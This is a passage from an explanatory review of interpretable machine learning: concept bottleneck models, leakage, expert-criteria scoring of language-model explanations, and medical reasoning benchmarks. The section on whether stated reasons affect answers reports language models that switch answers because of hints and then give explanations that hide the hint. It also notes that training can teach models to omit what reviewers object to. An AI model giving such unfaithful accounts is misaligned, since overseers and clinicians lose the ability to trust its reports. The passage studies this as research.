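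The bird test is also unusual because all photographs of a species have the same 112 concept labels, in a combination unique to that species. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most photographs of crows are labelled as showing black wings, every photograph of a crow gets that label, even if the wings are out of view. A model that recognises the species by any means can therefore predict every label without detecting the wings or any other labelled feature in the picture.

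### When two cases share every concept

A concept bottleneck model makes the same prediction for two patients with identical concept values, even if their outcomes differ. It is most accurate when it predicts the more common outcome for each group of identical cases. The same is true of Meehl's formulas and people with identical files.

Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, calculated the limit for a collection of 1,011 skin-lesion images. Each image has labels for the seven signs on a standard melanoma checklist. The labels form 305 different combinations, or profiles. In 255 of them, covering 705 images, every image has the same diagnosis. The other 50 profiles contain both melanomas and other lesions. These 50 cover 306 images, and choosing the more common diagnosis in each profile is right for 226 of them. The highest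 possible accuracy is therefore

(705 + 226) / 1,011 = 92.1%

Answering "not melanoma" every time would score 75.1%, so the seven signs are informative. However, the conflicts are concentrated among melanomas, the most important lesions to catch. Of the 252 melanomas, 136 (54%) share a profile with a lesion of another kind. A rule based on the seven signs could catch all 136 only by flagging every image in the 50 mixed profiles, which would add 170 false alarms.

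Some of the limit comes from the labels rather than the concepts. In one pair of images, a melanoma and a harmless growth called a seborrhoeic keratosis are both labelled as having hairpin-shaped blood vessels and none of the other signs. When Nápoles and colleagues looked at the melanoma again, its vessels seemed irregular rather than hairpin-shaped, and they could see irregular pigment that the labels left out. If dermatologists confirmed this, the seven signs would distinguish the two lesions.

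In other respects, 92.1% is too high. A profile that occurs only once can't conflict with anything, and the 1,011 images share 305 profiles, or about three images per profile on average. Data from more patients would probably reveal more conflicts.

Nápoles and colleagues conclude that no model limited to definite concept values can exceed 92.1% on these images. That limit holds for rules applied to the labels, but a concept bottleneck model predicts its own concept values. It may give different values to two images with the same labels, either because it detects a sign more accurately than the annotator did or because it makes a useful mistake. In the paper's tests, the models' concept values matched the labels at most 70% of the time.

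They deleted the 306 conflicting images, which made the benchmark cleaner but removed ambiguous cases of the kind clinics still have to diagnose. The best model then diagnosed 90% of the remaining test images correctly, though answering "not melanoma" every time would be right for about 84% of the filtered collection.

### A missing concept and a wrong correction

With real data, it's hard to tell a missing concept from a bad label. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating pictures of cartoon robots of two invented types. A robot's body parts determine how likely it is to belong to each type, and one feature that matters is whether its feet are pointed or flat. There are five kinds of pointed feet and five kinds of flat feet. The training pictures show only six of the ten, and the concept list names those six separately instead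 of naming "pointed" and "flat". A careful expert could make the same mistake after looking at a limited sample.

Forty percent of the test robots had one of the four unfamiliar kinds of foot. The correct answer to every foot concept for these robots is "no", so the concepts cannot represent that the feet are pointed. Even after the researchers corrected every concept, the bottleneck was right for only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest. Its overall accuracy remained about two points below the 88% of an ordinary network. With a complete concept list and the same corrections, the bottleneck reached 92% and was more accurate than the ordinary network.

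People would recognise a new kind of pointed foot as relevant as soon as they saw it, like Meehl's broken leg, but the list has no place for it. Skirzyński and colleagues also tested three designs that let extra information bypass the concepts, and none did better than the ordinary network, even with every concept corrected. In one design, the internal values contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a different form from the familiar ones, so a predictor trained on familiar feet could not use it.

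Those tests assumed perfect corrections. When a simulated expert answered each concept correctly 80% of the time, the bottleneck with a complete or nearly complete list gained 42% of what perfect corrections would have added. With corrections from a language model of about the same overall accuracy, it gained only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. How much corrections help therefore depends on how accurate the person is on the concepts the bottleneck gets wrong.

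Skirzyński and colleagues also tried fixing the direction of an effect, as Vallon and colleagues did for prostate cancer. They required that the presence of knees never lower a robot's score for one of the types. The true effect was negative, so the constraint effectively removed knees from the rule. Before a person made any corrections, this made the model more accurate, because it detected knees no better than chance. But correcting every concept then added only one or two points, compared with about eight without the constraint. The constrained model ended up less accurate, so comparing the two models only before corrections would have led to the wrong choice.

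### Accuracy that comes from somewhere else

The limit applies only if a concept value carries nothing beyond the concept's meaning. Most concept bottleneck models pass on a number between 0 and 1, or an unbounded score, which can hold more information than a yes or a no. Suppose a model gives "black wings" a value of 0.97 for crows and 0.93 for ravens. A person reads both as "yes", but the second part of the model can separate the species by checking whether the value is above 0.95. Information in a concept's value that goes beyond the concept's stated meaning is called leakage. Joint training encourages leakage because it also adjusts the concept values to reduce errors in the outcome. On the birds, Koh and colleagues gave concept errors a weight of only 0.01. Joint training then cut the species error from 24.3% to 19.9%, while the concept values stayed as accurate as before.

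Leakage can hide almost all the accuracy lost by making a model predict through concepts. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trained models to identify an object's shape in a set of images called MPI3D, using concepts such as colour and size that give little information about shape. The concept bottleneck model predicted every concept perfectly and identified the shape correctly 99.9% of the time, against 100% for an ordinary network, so the usual measures showed almost no loss. When the researchers forced each value in the bottleneck to carry information only about its own concept, accuracy fell to about 25%.

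They did this by adding a penalty during training. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the model's internal value towards 3 when the label is "yes" and towards −3 when it is "no". The penalty therefore penalises the model for giving different values to two crows, or to a crow and a raven that both have black wings. On three sets of ordinary photographs, including the birds, the strongest version of this penalty left models about two to four percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network. Removing all the extra information would probably reduce accuracy further, since the penalty removed only part of it from these more varied images.

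Some models don't depend on their concepts at all. To avoid the expense of labelling, developers often have a language model list the concepts and a vision-language model, which can score how well a phrase fits a picture, supply the values. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out an algebraic problem with many such designs. If h is the network's description of an image, the first stage multiplies it by a table of weights W<sub>c</sub> to get concept values, and the second multiplies those by W<sub>f</sub> to get the outcome. But

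W<sub>f</sub>(W<sub>c</sub>h) = (W<sub>f</sub>W<sub>c</sub>)h = Wh

so the two stages collapse into one. With enough concepts, the combined weights W can be almost anything, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues built a model of this kind whose concepts were random strings of letters, and another whose concepts were terms from Roman law. Both were right more than 85% of the time at sorting photographs into 100 categories. Putting a non-linear step between the image and the concept values prevents the collapse, although the values can still leak.

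People who try to correct a leaky model may make it worse. In the robot study, a bottleneck model whose concept labels came from a vision-language model was right 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers replaced every concept value with the true one, and dropped similarly when they only rounded the model's own values to "yes" or "no". The model had been relying on the decimals, which any correction erased.

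### Auditing the bird benchmark

Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020, 72 of which used the CUB bird photographs. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues first trained ordinary classifiers on the original attribute labels, which a person had assigned to each photograph separately. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while published concept models often exceed 70%.

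The audit then measured two gaps. The bypass gap is the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of a simple linear classifier that receives only the model's concept scores. A large bypass gap means the model is using something that doesn't appear in the scores. The encoding gap is that classifier's accuracy minus the accuracy of a similar classifier that receives the scores rounded to "yes" or "no". It shows how much information about the species is lost in rounding.

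Saralajew and colleagues applied both measures to a jointly trained concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model. The concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers but shows the user only one score for it. They trained each model twice, once with separate labels for each photograph and once with majority-vote labels for each species.

| Model and labels | Model's own accuracy | From concept scores | From rounded scores | Bypass gap (points) | Encoding gap (points) |
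|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, labels per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Bottleneck model, labels per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Embedding model, labels per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| Bottleneck model, labels per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 3.6 | 0.6 |

The embedding model clearly bypasses its displayed concepts. The bottleneck model's small bypass gaps are weaker evidence of bypassing, because that model can get from image to outcome only through its concepts, and the gaps may just reflect differences in how the researchers trained the two classifiers.

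Small gaps don't show that a model's concept scores reflect what is visible in the photograph, though. When all birds of a species shared the same labels, rounding the scores to yes or no lowered accuracy by less than one point, so almost all the information about the species was already in the yes-or-no answers. Those answers agreed with the species labels about 95% of the time, but the species labels agree with what people saw in the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that judged each photograph by what was visible in it couldn't match the species labels so closely. It has to use the kind of bird it has recognised to infer attributes that are out of view.

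To find where this information enters, Saralajew and colleagues trained versions of a model that predicts each concept from a limited part of the picture. When the network could use the whole bird, its concept scores identified the species 72% of the time. When each score had to come from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, this fell to 43%, close to the accuracy possible with the human labels. Part of the fall occurred because the model recognized the concepts less well, with concept accuracy dropping from 96% to 90%, since small patches can miss a shape or a pattern. Adding joint training to the patch model raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut concept accuracy to 71%.

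Even the patch model often based its scores on the wrong part of the bird. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135. Under species labels, the head is the best clue to the species and therefore to every other attribute, so the model used it to score wing and tail concepts. Blurring the relevant part lowered the embedding model's scores by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. An ornithologist who approved the concept "grey wing" would have approved only its name, because its score depended mostly on something other than the wing.

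Given the audit, limiting a classifier to attributes that an observer could confirm in the picture probably lowers its accuracy by well over the two to eight points that the original comparison in Koh's bird test suggests. A classifier that has only what people recorded in each photograph scores 45 points below the standard network's 82.5%. That gap overstates the loss, because each photograph had only one labeller, labellers sometimes made mistakes, and a yes-or-no label discards visible detail.

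### The case for letting information through

Leakage has a defender. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will often be too inaccurate to be worth having. The aim should be to control the extra information, and Espinosa Zarlenga calls it benign if it meets two conditions. Write C for the concepts, R for the extra information, X for the image and Y for the outcome. The first condition is

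I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

where I(Y; R | C) is how much R reveals about Y to someone who already knows C. The extra information must therefore supply everything useful in the image that the concepts leave out. The second condition is that it stays separate from the part of the model that a person changes when correcting a concept, so that a correction doesn't destroy it.

Training can encourage this by adding a penalty for outcome errors that remain after someone sets every concept to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga tested the penalty on the birds with only 22 concepts. A leak-free model identified the species 47.6% of the time, while a hybrid model with the same concepts and 500 unnamed values reached 73.3%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid model's accuracy kept improving as the researcher corrected more concepts. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of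 the five largest weights for a species, compared with 4.5 for two copies of the leak-free model trained from different random starts. Without the penalty, the hybrid model shared only 2.0 with the leak-free model.

This is good evidence that corrections can still be useful when a model has leakage. If two models both respond to corrections, but one is right 73% of the time and the other 48%, a doctor has a strong reason to prefer the more accurate one. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that the leak-free model can't explain what its concepts leave out either, and that experts also only partly explain their own decisions.

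The defence doesn't preserve the requirement that a model use only approved concepts. About 26 points of the hybrid model's accuracy came from values that nobody had named, and no expert could say whether those values reflected the shape of a bird's tail or the kind of tree the bird was sitting in. The comparison of weights doesn't settle this, because hundreds of small weights can together have more effect than the five largest. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models may learn shortcuts (patterns that predict the outcome in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere) but treats this as a problem of neural networks in general. It is the main problem for anyone who wanted the bottleneck in order to keep shortcuts out.

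Researchers can measure how much a model relies on its unnamed values. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, call such an extra route a side channel and run each case twice, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by values that don't depend on the image. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of cases in which the prediction stays the same. If replacing the side channel changes 180 predictions out of 1,000, the score is 82%. A model that relies heavily on both its concepts and its side channel can respond well to corrections and still score badly.

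Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy scored low even on a task that did not require the side channel. The task was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits themselves as concepts. Models flexible enough to do the addition from the digits alone still used the side channel. They solved the task from the concepts when training also penalised differences between their predictions with the side channel connected and disconnected. On photographs of celebrities, a model that judged whether the person was young was right 84.75% of the time with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also shifted the model's largest weights to concepts such as grey hair, when many had previously been on unnamed values. Some leakage that looks necessary therefore comes from how models are trained, and removing it barely reduces accuracy.

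A side channel may also make up for a rule that is too limited, rather than for a missing concept. Suppose an outcome occurs when exactly one of two signs is present. A weighted sum of the two signs can't express this, but a side channel can compute "the first without the second" and "the second without the first" and pass both to the rule. All the information then comes from approved concepts, so the better remedy is a rule that can combine concepts.

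### What each remedy gives up

The strictest remedy is to round every concept to a definite value before passing it to the second part of the model. Rounding removes differences of degree, so a slightly narrowed joint and a badly narrowed one may look the same, and the limit from missing concepts applies in full. In the tests by Almudévar and colleagues, a model with definite concept values was 1.9 points less accurate than an ordinary network on the birds and 76 points less accurate on the shapes. Rounding also doesn't guarantee that a value represents the concept it is named for, since the audit found information about the species in the rounded answers too. A hospital that chose this remedy would still need labels for what is visible in each image, and tests that hide the relevant part of the image to see whether the concept value changes.

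Adding unnamed values to the bottleneck recovers most of the accuracy, but people can no longer check everything the model bases its predictions on. This suits a model that gives advice and whose mistakes a person can catch by other means. If the hospital wants the bottleneck to exclude unapproved reasons, the unnamed values defeat that purpose, though a penalty like Debot and Marra's can be used to measure how much the accuracy really depends on them.

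A third approach takes concepts from a trained model and names them afterwards. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, begin with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another model's internal activity as many features, few of which are active at once. They also train an unrestricted predictor as a teacher. Their method then builds a small model one feature at a time. In each round, it finds the cases where the small model differs most from the teacher, looks at the parts of the input that the teacher used and the small model did not, and adds the feature that best accounts for the difference. It can stop early on easy cases, so some predictions need only a few features. On six image datasets, including skin lesions, and two text datasets, the finished models came close to the teacher's accuracy with far fewer concepts than earlier methods that also used no human labels.

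Naming the features is the last step. An automated system tests what makes each feature respond, for instance by editing an image to see whether the feature responds to colour or shape, and then proposes a name. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, which is practical for a few dozen features but not for thousands. They also warn that a well-named feature may still predict the outcome for the wrong reason.

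This keeps accuracy high because experts review the features a model already uses, rather than deciding in advance what counts as evidence. They can also learn from the model if a feature is a real sign they had missed. But the method selects features for how well they reproduce the teacher, including any shortcuts the teacher has learned. Testing the model before the review doesn't show how much accuracy it will lose if experts reject some of its features.

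Experts can also improve the list of concepts themselves. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) built XpertXAI, a model that sorts chest X-rays into lung cancer, four other conditions and healthy. Radiologists chose the phrases that should count as concepts, such as "nodule", and software found those phrases in the written reports for 35,893 X-rays, which avoided labelling each image by hand. Rafferty and colleagues report that XpertXAI classified X-rays more accurately than a standard image network and a concept model that had chosen its own concepts from the reports. The standard network had an average F1 score of 0.74 across the six classes. XpertXAI was also better at identifying the concepts in the reports, with an F1 of 0.84 against the other concept model's 0.80. The other model found almost as many of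 the true concepts but added many more false ones.

The model that used expert-approved concepts was therefore more accurate than these two models. Part of its advantage may again come from extra information, because the standard network learned from images and diagnoses but not from the reports. Rafferty and colleagues did not test a network that learned the same concepts alongside the diagnosis without a bottleneck. In Koh's knee test, comparison with such a network removed most of the advantage.

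The gain is clearer when the concepts are complete and training examples are few. In a second test by Skirzyński and colleagues, models checked pictures of finished Sudoku boards, using one concept for whether each row, column and block followed the rules. A board is valid exactly when all 27 concepts are true. The models could pass uncertain boards to a person, but had to be right on 99% of the boards they kept. The concept bottleneck model could handle 80% of the boards itself, while an ordinary network could handle only 3%. With just 1,000 boards in the dataset, learning 27 simple checks and a rule for combining them was much easier than learning to recognize a valid board directly.

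Chest X-rays have no such guarantee that the concepts are complete. XpertXAI's concepts are phrases radiologists already use to describe these diseases, so they may cover the diagnoses unusually well. But if radiologists never write about a pattern in the lungs, it can't become a concept this way, however well it predicts disease.

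## Scoring a language model's written explanation against expert criteria

A rule about the written explanation is easier to impose than a concept bottleneck, because nobody has to label concepts or rebuild the model. Language models will explain an answer when asked, but without an expert reading each explanation, it is hard to check thousands of them for the reasons experts would want. Wong suggests in *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge* that experts have largely ignored machine learning explanations because they are often unclear and don't match how experts think. Wong helped build two benchmarks that measure this mismatch.

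### From highlighted regions to sentences

Jin and colleagues built the earlier benchmark, FIX, for explanations that highlight parts of the input. For images of gallbladder surgery, a highlighted region's score is the area it shares with an organ experts have outlined, divided by the total area the two cover. If the region covers 100 pixels and the organ 80, with 60 in common, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. Common methods of grouping pixels or words scored poorly, though they weren't trained on the experts' outlines.

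Its successor, T-FIX, scores written explanations. Havaldar and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 search the research literature and draft a list of criteria for each task, with citations. Five medical experts, three cosmologists and two psychologists then removed criteria they thought wrong, added missing ones and revised the lists until they were satisfied.

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, applies the criteria. It splits an explanation into claims that each state one fact, and discards those that have no support in the patient's data or don't help explain the prediction. It keeps about 77% of claims. It then groups these by the criterion they relate to, and scores each group 1 if it meets its criterion completely, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. It groups claims because some criteria need several facts. For example, a patient meets the SIRS criterion for sepsis only with at least two of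 its signs.

A claim's score a<sub>i</sub> is the highest score of any group it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. Discarded claims also get 0. The explanation's score is the average over all n claims:

score = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub>

Suppose an explanation makes five claims about a patient. The claims that the temperature is 102°F and that the heart rate is 118 score 1 each, because together they meet the SIRS criterion. The claim that the patient is 64 scores 0.5, because it is just under the experts' threshold of 65. The claim that the patient looks distressed scores 0 because it matches no criterion, and the claim that the patient is at high risk scores 0 because it only repeats the prediction. The average is 2.5/5, or 0.5.

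Deleting the last two sentences would raise the score to 0.83 without adding any medical content. An explanation that mentioned only the temperature and heart rate would score 1, however much it left out. The score also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. "The patient is not at risk because they are 37" gets full marks for using age properly, even if the patient has sepsis.

Members of the research team reviewed 35 explanations to check GPT-5-mini's work and put its accuracy at 87% to 94%, depending on the step. But they agreed with each other only moderately on filtering, grouping and scoring (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.4, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The outside experts mostly agreed with the scores they reviewed. One exception was a claim that a fading signal showed an object to be a Type Ia supernova. GPT-5-mini gave the claim full marks, but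 the experts thought it deserved half because other short-lived objects fade the same way.

### Good explanations for wrong answers

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on seven tasks, with about 100 cases per task. They used four prompts. The simplest asked only for an answer and an explanation, and the others told the model to reason step by step, question its own reasoning, or break the problem into smaller questions. The table gives results for the simplest prompt.

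| Task | Average alignment score | Range across models | Performance across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions in online comments | 0.89 | 0.87–0.92 | 27–41% correct |
| Rating politeness from 1 to 5 | 0.87 | 0.83–0.89 | mean squared error 0.68–1.05 |
| Estimating properties of the universe from maps of matter | 0.82 | 0.74–0.90 | mean squared error 0.035–0.097 |
| Classifying supernovae and other changing objects | 0.76 | 0.63–0.89 | 4–24% correct |
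| Finding safe areas to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.68 | 0.54–0.76 | overlap with the correct area 0.01–0.29 |
| Predicting cardiac arrest | 0.49 | 0.32–0.68 | 39–68% correct |
| Predicting sepsis | 0.44 | 0.36–0.56 | 59–65% correct |

Medical explanations scored lowest, with sepsis at the bottom. The more elaborate prompts generally didn't help. High explanation scores often accompanied poor answers. GPT-5-mini's explanations for supernovae averaged 0.89, but only 19% of its classifications were right. On sepsis, the model with the best-aligned explanations was the least accurate of the six, and the model with the worst-aligned explanations was the most accurate, though the differences in accuracy were within the margin of error.

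Havaldar and colleagues also found no consistent correlation within each task between how well explanations aligned with expert criteria and how accurate the answers were. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they inferred that strong models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. In a later version, they conclude only that alignment and accuracy are largely independent.

The later version also calculates how large a correlation the tests could have detected. With 100 cases, a test has an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 and a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 would still be useful, since the psychologists' assessments of job candidates correlated less than that with performance. But if the true correlation were 0.2 for all 28 combinations of task and prompt, about half of the tests should have detected it. A weak relationship could also be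 hidden by noise in the scoring, or by little variation in scores on tasks where almost every explanation does well.

The change in the conclusion was justified because the score covers only the written explanation. A model might base its answer on temperature and heart rate but describe them too vaguely to score well, or mention both and base its answer on something else. Even a model that always used the experts' criteria could show no correlation if it used them equally in the cases it got right and wrong.

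The criteria may also reflect the experts' own reasoning less than the name "expert alignment" suggests, because the experts edited a list that a language model had drafted. Approving a reasonable sentence is easier than noticing what a list leaves out, so the experts might have written different criteria if they had started from scratch. Where they kept the draft, the score measures whether one language model's explanations match what another language model found in the literature.

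### Prompting a model to think like a doctor

T-FIX scores whatever explanation a model gives, whereas other researchers have told models how to reason and then measured accuracy. An early example, *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on about 500 diagnostic questions from the US medical licensing exam, without the multiple-choice options. Each prompt included two worked examples of the requested kind of reasoning.

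| Reasoning the prompt asked for | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 46% | 76% |
| Matching symptoms and signs to diseases | 48% | 77% |
| Working from the biology of the disease | 40% | 78% |
| Listing possible diagnoses and narrowing them down | 38% | 78% |
| Updating the probability of a diagnosis with each finding | 42% | 72% |

Two of the doctors' methods made GPT-3.5 significantly worse, but none of the differences was statistically significant for GPT-4. On about 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, listing and narrowing down diagnoses scored 34%, compared with 38% for ordinary reasoning. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 11 points worse to 2 points better.

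Savage and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have reached its answers in its usual way and then written them up in the requested style. If so, the doctors' methods changed only the wording, which is why they did not make the answers worse.

The reasoning could still help a reader judge an answer even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it, much like the highlighted words in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system. In a sample of 100 explanations, 65% of those for wrong answers contained a false statement or faulty logic, compared with 18% of those for right answers. If these rates held for a model that is right 78% of the time, finding such an error would raise the chance that the answer was wrong from 22% to about 50%, and finding none would lower it to about 11%.

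### Training on guidelines and rubrics

Training can change a model more deeply than a prompt can. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, used Sepsis-3, an official definition of sepsis that works as a fixed rule. It scores six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the scores, giving a total called SOFA. In their version, a patient with a suspected infection has sepsis if

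SOFA (hours 25–48) − SOFA (hours 1–24) ≥ 2

A small language model was trained on 15,000 examples with every step of the rule written out. To predict sepsis from the first day's records, it had to forecast the second day's measurements and then apply the rule to them.

The language model applied the rule almost perfectly, and in nearly every explanation each step followed from the one before. Its forecasts were much worse. Even the best version, which had help from a separate forecasting network, predicted the second day's SOFA total correctly only 24% of the time and found 39% of the sepsis cases. Its F1 score was 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the same system trained to give only the answer and 0.30 to 0.33 for boosted trees.

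So writing out the experts' rule reduced accuracy little, if at all, here. But this was an easy test of the requirement, because the rule also defined the correct answers. A sign the experts hadn't approved could not show that the definition was wrong about a patient, and extra information could help only with the forecast. The results also show that an explanation can follow an official guideline at every step and still reach the wrong answer if the numbers it starts from are wrong.

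On broader guidelines, the outcome depends on the training method. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) compares several methods that use decision flows, the sequences of choices a guideline prescribes for a case. Training a model to imitate annotated flows made it follow the guidelines more closely but lowered its accuracy. Rewarding it for correct answers raised accuracy but did less for adherence. Using the flows as part of the reward improved both accuracy and adherence, compared with either method alone, in two families of models.

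The drop in accuracy from imitation is direct evidence that making a model reason like the experts can reduce its capability. The combined method suggests the loss is avoidable if training also rewards right answers. But in that method, the model being trained helps write the flows it is rewarded for matching, so any mistakes in its knowledge of the guidelines can enter the reward.

Developers can also reward a model for meeting a rubric at each step. *FaithMed* (2026) does this for evidence-based medicine, in which a doctor asks a clear question, finds evidence, appraises it, applies it to the patient and assesses the result. Removing the reward for any one of the last four steps lowered the model's score on that step by 8 to 9 points, much more than it lowered the scores on the other steps. Models learn what the rubric rewards, but a score from the same rubric can't show whether they reason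 better or only write text that fits the rubric better.

### Guidelines for reading images

In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) tested guidelines on breast ultrasound, mammography and the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. They gave a language model that can read images each training picture, its labelled concepts, the correct answer and a summary of the relevant guideline (for the birds, a condensed field guide), and had it write a report on the picture. They then trained an image network to match each picture with its report while predicting the concepts and the diagnosis.

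| Version | Ultrasound (AUC) | Mammography (AUC) | Birds (share correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard image network | 0.935 | 0.824 | 85.7% |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.918 | 0.818 | 67.0% |
| Concept bottleneck, with guideline reports | 0.920 | 0.831 | 72.9% |
| Concepts and diagnosis predicted side by side | 0.936 | 0.832 | 82.3% |
| Side by side, with guideline reports | 0.942 | 0.840 | 86.1% |

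Using the guideline reports improved results on all three datasets, with or without a bottleneck. The gains on the two medical datasets were small, between 0.002 and 0.013, and some were within the variation between training runs. Even with the reports, the bottleneck reduced performance by 0.022 on ultrasound, 0.009 on mammography and 13 percentage points on birds.

The best-performing version could use information beyond what the guideline mentions. It was also trained on the reports, and it predicted the diagnosis directly from the image features rather than from the concepts. A separate language model then wrote the explanation from the diagnosis, the predicted concepts and the guideline, so the explanation need not include what produced the diagnosis. The results show that experts' knowledge can help train a model, but they don't show that a model can rely on that knowledge alone.

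Harmanani and colleagues also had general-purpose models read the images themselves, with the guideline in the prompt. A radiologist scored 20 explanations per model on whether the model interpreted each sign correctly, combined the signs sensibly and chose the right risk category for the signs described. On ultrasound, Google's medical model MedGemma scored 99% or 100% on all three criteria but found only 35% of the cancers. The researchers' own system found 82.5%, though its explanations scored lower, between 86% and 98%.

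A model can get full marks for its reasoning by describing a smooth edge that isn't in the image and then correctly explaining that smooth edges suggest a harmless lump. Harmanani and colleagues suspect that some models mention whichever signs make the simplest story, avoiding conflicting evidence in the image. Scoring the reasoning alone would therefore have ranked the model that was worse at diagnosis first.

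### Does the stated reason affect the answer?

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that checklists "verify what is stated, not why it was stated". To find out why, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. They removed the information behind one step of a model's reasoning from the question and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models, most of them open, to name the clinical concepts behind each answer, then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time. About 23% of the deletions changed the answer (21% for correct answers and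 40% for incorrect ones). Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

These figures probably understate how much the models relied on their stated reasons. For example, the four-item sepsis checklist from earlier flags anyone with at least three items. If a patient has all four, deleting any one doesn't change the result, so by this test none of them mattered, even though the checklist uses nothing else. If a patient has exactly three, deleting any one does change the result. Clear cases therefore score low even when the explanation is completely faithful. This could account for much of the gap between right and wrong answers, since models are more often right on clear cases. Consistent with this, Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed the answer more often on harder questions.

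Hints give cleaner evidence of whether a model's explanation reports what influenced its answer. Researchers add a suggested answer to the question and pick out the cases where the model switches to it, because the hint almost certainly affected those answers. They then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. When Afolabi and colleagues hinted at a wrong option, the three models chose it between 74% and 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it in about half the cases. The other explanations gave medical reasons for the answer, and a doctor reading them would have seen no sign of the hint.

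The largest of these studies, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 general-knowledge and science questions with six kinds of hint. Earlier work had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In Young's tests, the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models. A model's training method and family predicted the rate better than its size did. These differences make it risky to apply any one figure to newer models. The rate also depends on the classification method, since three automated methods gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart on the same cases.

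Young also compared the reasoning models write before answering with the answer text users normally read. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. A hospital that scores only the final explanation could therefore miss an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an argument that then determines its answer. The stated reasoning would be incomplete but not false. This is a fair point about definitions, but it doesn't much help a hospital that wants to keep unapproved influences out. An explanation can give only approved reasons and still omit the influence that changed the answer, just as leakage lets a concept's value carry information that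 its name doesn't describe.

Raising the score on the text may not close this gap. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can make it less informative, because the model may learn to leave out whatever a reviewer would object to. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't solve the problem either. Young describes an earlier experiment in which training led models to exploit hints more often, but the models mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time.

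Changing the details of a case tests whether a model follows a guideline better than scoring its explanation does. *MedGuideX* (2026) makes two edits to each test case, one that should change the action recommended under the guideline and one that shouldn't. For sepsis, a hospital could raise a patient's temperature past the threshold in one copy of the record and change the postcode in another, then compare the model's warnings. A model that mentions temperature in its explanation but doesn't use it to decide would fail this test, even if the explanation scored well.

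## Signals that expert features leave out and false signals they exclude

Restricting a model to features that experts have approved excludes both accidental patterns and undiscovered signs of disease, so how much accuracy the model loses depends on which of these it would otherwise have used. Research on knee pain provides some of the best evidence that experts can miss a real sign.

### Pain that the radiologist's grade doesn't explain

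In the United States, Black patients with knee arthritis report much more pain than other patients. Radiologists use the Kellgren–Lawrence scale to grade the disease from 0 to 4 on X-rays, and earlier studies found that most of the difference in pain remained among patients with the same grade. This suggests causes outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, only if the grade captures everything inside the knee that causes pain. But Kellgren and Lawrence developed their scale in the 1950s in white British populations.

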